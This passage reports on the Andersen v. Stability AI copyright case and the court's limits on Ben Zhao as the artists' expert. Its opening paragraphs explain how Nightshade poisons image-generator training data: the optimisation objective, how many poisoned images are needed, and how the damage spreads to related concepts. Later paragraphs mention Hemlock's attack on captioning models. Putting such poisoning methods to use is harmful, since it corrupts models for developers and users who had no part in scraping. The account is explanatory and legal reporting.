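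The obvious way to do this is to upload pictures of cats labelled "dog". It works, but takes 500 to 1,000 pictures, and a filter that compares captions with images catches most of them. Nightshade hides the cat inside a real picture of a dog. The program picks captions that are strongly about dogs, finds the photographs that belong to them, and has an image generator produce typical pictures of cats. It then makes small changes to each dog photograph until a model's feature extractor reads it as a cat, by minimising

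‖F(*x* + δ) − F(*x*ᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − *p*, 0).

Here *x* is the dog photograph, *x*ᵃ is the generated cat, δ is the change and F is the feature extractor. Nightshade penalizes visible changes in the same way as Glaze, with a slightly looser limit *p* of 0.07. The important difference is that Glaze aims at the same subject in another style, while Nightshade can aim at a different subject, in this case a cat, even though people still see a correctly captioned dog.

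A few such pictures can have a large effect because even common subjects make up a tiny part of a training set. The word "dragon" appears in about 0.05% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetics, a part of LAION-5B. Ordinary pictures of dragons also vary a great deal, so they pull the model in different directions during training, while the poisoned ones all pull it in the same direction. When the team updated existing models with 100,000 new images, about 100 poisoned ones were usually enough to corrupt a subject. The same result took 800 with Glaze's method. Poisoning "dog" also corrupted "puppy" and "husky", and a model with 250 poisoned subjects drew badly even when asked for "a person".

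The figure of 100 images applies only to a fairly small update. In models that the team trained from scratch, the poisoned images had to equal about 2% of the clean images related to the subject for the attack to work. LAION-Aesthetics has roughly 620,000 images of dragons and closely related subjects. If the ratio held at that scale, a company training a new model on the whole collection would have to pick up some 12,500 poisoned dragon images. That would take a lot of coordination between artists, but it might not be impossible. The team released Nightshade as a free app in January 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days.

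In the Nightshade paper, the team thanks Ortiz, Zhang, McKernan, Andersen and Rutkowski, among others, "without whom this project would not be possible". Half of the plaintiffs had therefore helped with a tool designed to damage the kind of model they were suing over, a connection that became important when the artists later chose Zhao as an expert witness. The acknowledgement does not specify what each of them did or suggest that Nightshade was part of the legal strategy.

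Critics understandably call Nightshade sabotage. The team itself calls it an "attack", and it can harm users of a model who had no part in collecting the images. Someone with a grudge could also use it against a developer that had licensed its data. The team's defence is that opt-out lists and do-not-scrape notices are voluntary, and artists can't check whether anyone obeys them. Nightshade makes it expensive to ignore them. If a developer detects the poisoned pictures and discards them, the artists' work stays out of training, as they asked. This is a reasonable answer to a company that takes work without permission, but it assumes that the company can't clean the pictures and use them anyway. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, was built to clean poisoned pictures so that they can be used for training.

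### Ortiz in the Senate

Ortiz testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 July 2023, a week before the hearing at which her lawyers gave up her first copyright claims. In her written testimony, she called AI companies' practices "a dire threat to many American jobs, including mine". The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023) also includes the general counsel of Universal Music Group, so a much richer industry was arguing alongside the artists.

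Ben Brooks of Stability AI, one of the companies Ortiz was suing, was on the same panel. Senator Mazie Hirono asked him whether Stability paid for its training data, and he replied, "There is no arrangement in place." Hirono then asked Ortiz if she thought that was wrong. "A hundred percent, Senator," she said. Her lawyers put the exchange into the amended complaint that November. Brooks's answer confirms that Stability had no licences, but whether it needed any depends on fair use.

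### Cara and the allied organisations

Jingna Zhang was a plaintiff, had helped with both of the lab's tools, and founded Cara, a portfolio and social site for artists that keeps AI-generated pictures out of portfolios. Cara worked with the Glaze team so that members could cloak their pictures through the site without needing a powerful computer. In June 2024, TechCrunch reported that Cara had grown from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in a week, as artists left Instagram over Meta's plans to train AI on their posts. Zhang's copyright claims were separate from Cara's work with Glaze, and the university was not a party to the suit.

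By mid-2023 the lab was also campaigning for artists' rights with the Concept Art Association and EGAIR, a European group that wants tighter regulation of AI. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues describe these collaborations as continuing and also mention "government representatives", without naming an agency. The US Copyright Office opened a public inquiry into AI that August, and the Concept Art Association had budgeted for answering requests of this kind. Anyone could respond to the inquiry, so it is better described as a forum for the campaigners than as a partner.

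### Artists and others who disagreed

The campaign did not represent all artists. In September 2023, more than 70 artists who use generative AI in their work signed an open letter to Congress, published by Creative Commons, asking for a voice in any new rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (Center for Art Law, 2024) notes that other opponents were enthusiasts for the technology, some of whom set up a website, Stable Diffusion Frivolous, to rebut the lawsuit.

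Many artists on the campaign's side had no objection to the technology itself. One respondent to the Glaze survey wrote that if companies asked permission and paid artists, and users paid for the software, "I would have no problem". The journalist Brian Merchant, whom Butterick quotes, similarly described the lawsuit and the Animation Guild's organising as efforts to win consent over how people use the technology. An artist who works with a generator trained on licensed pictures could also support that demand. Nightshade is harder to reconcile with the demand for consent when the poisoned pictures reach a developer who did ask permission.

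## The court limits Ben Zhao's role as the artists' expert, 2025 to 2026

In the spring of 2025, the artists chose Ben Zhao as an expert witness. Judge Orrick had let the case go forward to discovery the previous August, and the artists needed someone who could examine the companies' code and explain to a jury how an image generator uses the pictures it learned from. The companies objected that Zhao had built Nightshade, which is designed to damage models like theirs, and that their secrets might help him do it better. They never disputed his qualifications, but two judges agreed with their objection.

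### Why the artists wanted Zhao

A protective order limited who could see confidential material the two sides exchanged in the lawsuit. Under its strictest labels, only lawyers and a few others, including outside experts, could see source code and other sensitive material. A company that objected to an expert had to prove that the risk of harm from showing that person the material outweighed the other side's need to show it.

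The artists had named two experts by June. Ayyub Ibrahim, a data scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would search the training data for the artists' pictures, to help prove that the companies had copied them. Zhao would examine the models themselves. In a letter to the court on 2 June, the artists' lawyers said he would explain how a model's output depends on its training pictures, when it reproduces them, and whether the companies could have prevented this. Those points matter to two questions that Orrick had left open in 2024 and that searching the training data can't settle: whether a trained model contains copies of the artists' work, and whether the companies have a fair use defence.

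The lawyers described Zhao as "virtually irreplaceable". He had published more than 190 papers, and authors suing Anthropic and OpenAI had already named him as an expert. The lawyers argued that few independent researchers had his standing, because big technology companies had hired many of the other leading ones.

### The companies' objection

All four companies opposed giving Zhao their source code and training data, though they did not object to every use of him as a witness. In their reply of 4 June, they said his mission was "to develop tools of sabotage". *Sarah Andersen v. Stability AI parties dispute*, a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, observed that artists could see the same tools as self-help. It also pointed out, as the companies had, that Zhao's other cases were about books and language models, which Glaze and Nightshade do not attack.

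The artists answered that Zhao was an academic funded by research grants who did not compete with the companies for customers, and that his tools hurt a company only if it took artists' work without permission. Zhao stated under oath that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished and that the companies' training data would not help him develop them. The artists' lawyers went further and said that access would bring "zero substantive benefit" to his research, because neither the code nor the data would show whether a company had found and removed Nightshaded pictures or built defences against his tools. This may be true of the first Stable Diffusion, which came out before either tool existed, but it is harder to believe of later models, since the code that filters pictures before training is an obvious place to look for such a defence.

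The companies had a better argument about Hemlock, the lab's next project. The paper, dated 27 June 2025, studies whether altered pictures can fool the AI programs that caption training images, so that a generator learns from the wrong captions. Zhao and his co-authors planned to release a tool for artists. They also complained that they could not get "any concrete information" about SDXL's training data or the source of its captions. SDXL is a Stability model, and the artists wanted Zhao to inspect its training data.

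Zhao's sworn statement about Glaze and Nightshade could therefore be accurate, and the companies could still have a legitimate concern. A researcher might ask where SDXL's captions came from simply to describe how the model was made, but someone building Hemlock could also use the answer to decide which captioning programs to attack. The paper predicted "a cat-and-mouse game" that would make image generators more expensive to develop. The companies quoted this and portrayed Zhao as the cat in Stability AI's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025), a joint brief from August.

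Zhao could have compromised by pausing his work on such tools after seeing the material, but he and the artists would not agree to this. The artists later argued that even a temporary restriction on his research would violate his freedom of speech. The companies replied that the artists had already accepted something similar in the protective order, which bars people who see the most confidential material from working on patent applications for two years. So experts do give up some later work in return for access. But a patent restriction is a much smaller sacrifice for a professor than halting his main line of research, and Zhao's refusal is understandable.

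### Judge Cisneros's order

Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros, who handles evidence disputes in the case, asked for extra briefs and heard the lawyers in person before ruling on 14 July 2025. In her *Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she weighed the risk of harm to the companies against the artists' need for Zhao to see the material.

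In assessing the risk, she rejected the artists' narrow definition of a competitor. The protective order barred anyone who had worked for a competitor from acting as an expert but did not define "competitor," so she asked whether showing Zhao the material could cause competitive harm. She adopted the companies' phrase that his work was "in functional competition" with theirs, because it makes their models less reliable. One of her examples was a model that draws a leather purse when asked for a cow. She would not consider the argument that the tools harm only companies that misuse art, because whether these companies had misused it was the central question of the lawsuit.

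The court's reasoning doesn't depend on the word "competition," which is an odd one for a professor giving away free software. A product's source code would be useful both to a rival who wants to outsell it and to an opponent who wants it to fail. But people who study how to attack AI systems often know a great deal about how those systems work and fail. If courts apply the same reasoning widely, plaintiffs may lose access to many of the experts they most need.

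Cisneros was concerned that Zhao might use the companies' secrets inadvertently. However hard he tried to keep them separate in his mind, they might become "intertwined with his other knowledge" and influence a later tool. His promise to use the material only in the lawsuit did not change the result, because it covered only deliberate use. She did not accuse him of bad faith. She believed his statement that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially complete, and called his refusal to give up other work "a wholly legitimate choice".

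After finding a risk, Cisneros said that Zhao could see the material only if he had "unique knowledge" of AI image generation. An expert could be much better than every available alternative and still fail this test if one other person was qualified. The artists' lawyers hadn't helped their case by calling Zhao "one of the preeminent researchers in his field", and Cisneros italicized "one of" when quoting the phrase.

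A Google Scholar search for "text-to-image" returned about 19,700 results since 2022, and the companies had argued that the artists must be able to find somebody among all those authors. This is weak evidence by itself, because it doesn't show how many of the authors work for AI companies, how many could explain the subject to a jury or how many would agree to testify against the industry. Cisneros accepted that the pool of independent experts was small, but a specific example persuaded her that it contained more than one person.

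The example was Emily Wenger of Duke University, who was already an expert on image generators in a similar lawsuit against Google. Sarah Andersen and Jingna Zhang are also plaintiffs in that case, and some of their lawyers are the same. The judge there had approved Wenger over Google's objections four days before Cisneros ruled. But Wenger is Zhao's former student and a co-author of the Glaze paper. Cisneros mentioned the first connection but not the second, and expressly declined to say whether she would let Wenger see the companies' material in this case.

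Wenger's appointment shows that Zhao was not the only person who could explain these models. It is much weaker evidence that the artists had an alternative whom the companies would accept. The companies would have had some difficulty objecting to Wenger, whom they had put forward themselves, but they could have pointed to Wenger's work on Glaze. The artists would then have had to argue that helping to create one protective tool is different from leading a lab that was still making new ones. That distinction is sensible, and Cisneros's reliance on Zhao's future work would have supported it, but the artists might still have lost.

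### Judge Orrick's review

The artists asked Orrick to overturn the order, but they had little chance because a judge may reverse a magistrate's ruling of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Orrick refused on 29 August 2025 in his *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

Orrick admitted that the situation was new, since none of the cases the lawyers cited involved an expert who sold nothing, but whose research could disrupt the other side's products. He acknowledged that Cisneros's ruling "expands" the idea of a competitor to include such a person, but thought she had applied the principles of those cases correctly. The companies had offered no sworn statements about the danger, but Orrick thought they didn't need any because the potential harm was "readily apparent". He also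 said he agreed with Cisneros's findings, which goes further than deciding that she had made no clear mistake.

Zhao may still testify and advise the artists, but may not see material that the companies have properly marked as highly confidential. He could therefore test Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and explain in general how such models memorise pictures. Midjourney has never released its model, so he would have to rely mostly on what an ordinary customer can see. The artists needed someone else to look at the code. Orrick anticipated this and told them to discuss a new timetable with the companies if they had good cause for more time.

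### The search for another expert

The artists first raised a new timetable in January 2026, four and a half months later. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed on 13 January, the artists said they wanted more time because they planned to amend their complaint, the evidence was complex and slow to collect, and they were having difficulty finding a qualified machine-learning expert "willing to serve as a testifying expert".

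The last reason suggests that the companies' search of Google Scholar was the wrong test, because plenty of people may be able to explain an image generator without wanting to testify in a class action against four AI companies. However, the artists did not describe their own search or mention Zhao in their explanation, and they had an obvious interest in making the search sound difficult.

The companies said any delay was entirely the artists' fault. According to Runway, the artists had sent it requests for documents in August and October 2025 but did not meet to discuss them until 1 December. Runway said the artists' lawyers then refused to discuss the substance at two meetings and had not been in touch about the requests since 12 December. The artists disputed the companies' account in general terms, saying they had responded on time and in good faith while handling four defendants at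 once.

Both explanations may be partly right. The artists had chosen Zhao to examine the models, and replacing him after he lost access plausibly took months. But the loss of Zhao does not explain the slow meetings about Runway's documents, and the artists could have told Orrick about the problem in the autumn, when he had just invited them to.

### The evidence

An expert would have had a lot of training data to examine. Runway had delivered more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data on hard drives, and Stability had provided about 100 terabytes online, in more than 260,000 separate objects with no index. The artists asked Stability for the guide it used to navigate the data. Stability replied that it had handed over the data as it normally kept it, and that the artists had not asked for a guide in their original requests. Zhao's expertise would have been useful here, although Ibrahim was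 also supposed to work on the training data.

The artists had less success with Midjourney. They asked for every dataset the company had trained on, calling these "among the most crucial evidence in this case". Cisneros refused in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), issued on 27 June. She limited the artists to datasets from LAION because their copyright claims against Midjourney were about copying from that source. They could ask again if they could explain concretely how the contents of the other datasets would help them answer a fair use defence.

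DeviantArt had no LAION training data to hand over, but the artists wanted to search the files of four more of its employees, including a machine-learning engineer and the head of data. Both sides argued the issue to Cisneros in a joint letter of 3 December, *Andersen, et al v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She issued an order on 12 December, and by January DeviantArt was reviewing the four employees' documents under that order.

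The artists had to produce documents too, and by January they had turned over more than 180,000 pages. Excluding code and training data, that was more than any one of the companies had produced. Runway wanted documents that Andersen and Zhang had produced in the Google case, and Midjourney was asking for more detail about the looks that the artists claimed as trade dress.

Two of Cisneros's orders in 2026 dealt with money. In March she ordered Stability to list its enterprise customers, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen’s discovery request* (2026). She agreed with the artists that the list was relevant to fair use, which depends partly on how commercial a use is and whether it harms the market for the original work. The list could help the artists find businesses that might otherwise have paid for illustration.

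In November she ordered the artists to state all their art-related income from 2020 through 2025, source by source, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. They did not have to hand over their tax returns. The companies had asked for the figures, which could help either side. They cover more than two years before Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public, so they should allow a much better before-and-after comparison than artists' anecdotes since 2022 about lost commissions. The comparison will still need care because the pandemic affected artists' incomes early in that period, and the 2023 Hollywood strikes cut off film work for concept artists like Karla Ortiz.

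### The third amended complaint and the remaining plaintiffs

On 12 January 2026, the artists asked Orrick for permission to file a third amended complaint to add evidence of further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt and refine the proposed class definitions. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Plaintiffs seek leave to file 3rd amended complaint* (2026) reports that the new allegations included DeviantArt's use of works that Zhang had registered. The artists said they had found the additional infringement in the companies' documents, many of which the companies had produced on the deadline. Broader claims against Midjourney might have given the artists a new reason to ask for the datasets that Cisneros had refused them.

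In the joint statement, the companies said only that they would respond to the new complaint as the rules required, so they do not seem to have planned to oppose the request to amend. It is unclear whether Orrick granted it. As of October 2026, the case still consisted of copyright claims against all four companies and trademark claims against Midjourney, but that would be true with or without the amendment.

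Eight plaintiffs remained in January: Andersen, Ortiz, Zhang, Greg Rutkowski, Gregory Manchess, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye and Adam Ellis. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), a law firm's summary of the August 2024 ruling, lists ten. Kelly McKernan and Hawke Southworth had since left, probably by 25 April 2025, when the other eight filed a routine disclosure together. The most likely reason is that they had run out of claims. Orrick's 2024 ruling had left them only a chance to rewrite the claim for unjust enrichment, which was no longer part of the case by 2026. McKernan, whose name people had typed into thousands of Midjourney prompts, was no longer a plaintiff when the court began to examine artists' lost income.

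### The new schedule

As of the end of 2025, the court was scheduled to hear arguments on class certification and summary judgment on 4 November 2026, and the trial was to begin on 5 April 2027. Class certification is the judge's approval of the proposed group, which the artists' lawyers estimated to number in the millions. Summary judgment decides claims without a trial when the essential facts are not in dispute.

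The artists asked for four more months in January. Orrick gave them about three and moved the hearing to 17 February 2027. Chat GPT Is Eating the World commented that the case, the first copyright lawsuit against generative AI companies, had dropped to the bottom of its list of cases in line for the next ruling on fair use.

On 28 September 2026, Orrick granted the artists another extension, over Stability's objection. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new dates.

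| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Opening expert reports | 8 December 2026 |
| Responding expert reports | 25 January 2027 |
| Reply expert reports | 11 March 2027 |
| End of expert discovery | 12 April 2027 |
| Motions for class certification and summary judgment | 17 June 2027 |
| Opposing briefs | 29 July 2027 |
| Reply briefs | 3 September 2027 |
| Hearing on both motions | 29 September 2027 |

There is no longer a trial date. PayAuthors calls this the second extension of roughly three months in 2026, but the dates it gives don't match that description. The opening reports moved by only two months, from 9 October, while the hearing is more than seven months later than the February date. Either Orrick allowed much more time between the reports and the hearing, or he had already changed the schedule another time before this extension.

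The artists are unlikely to get more time to find or prepare an expert. Orrick let the two sides agree to change some dates, but not those for the opening reports, the reply or the hearing. "I do not expect to grant any further continuances," he wrote. On 6 October he refused the two sides' joint request for more time to answer written questions about the basis of their claims and defences.
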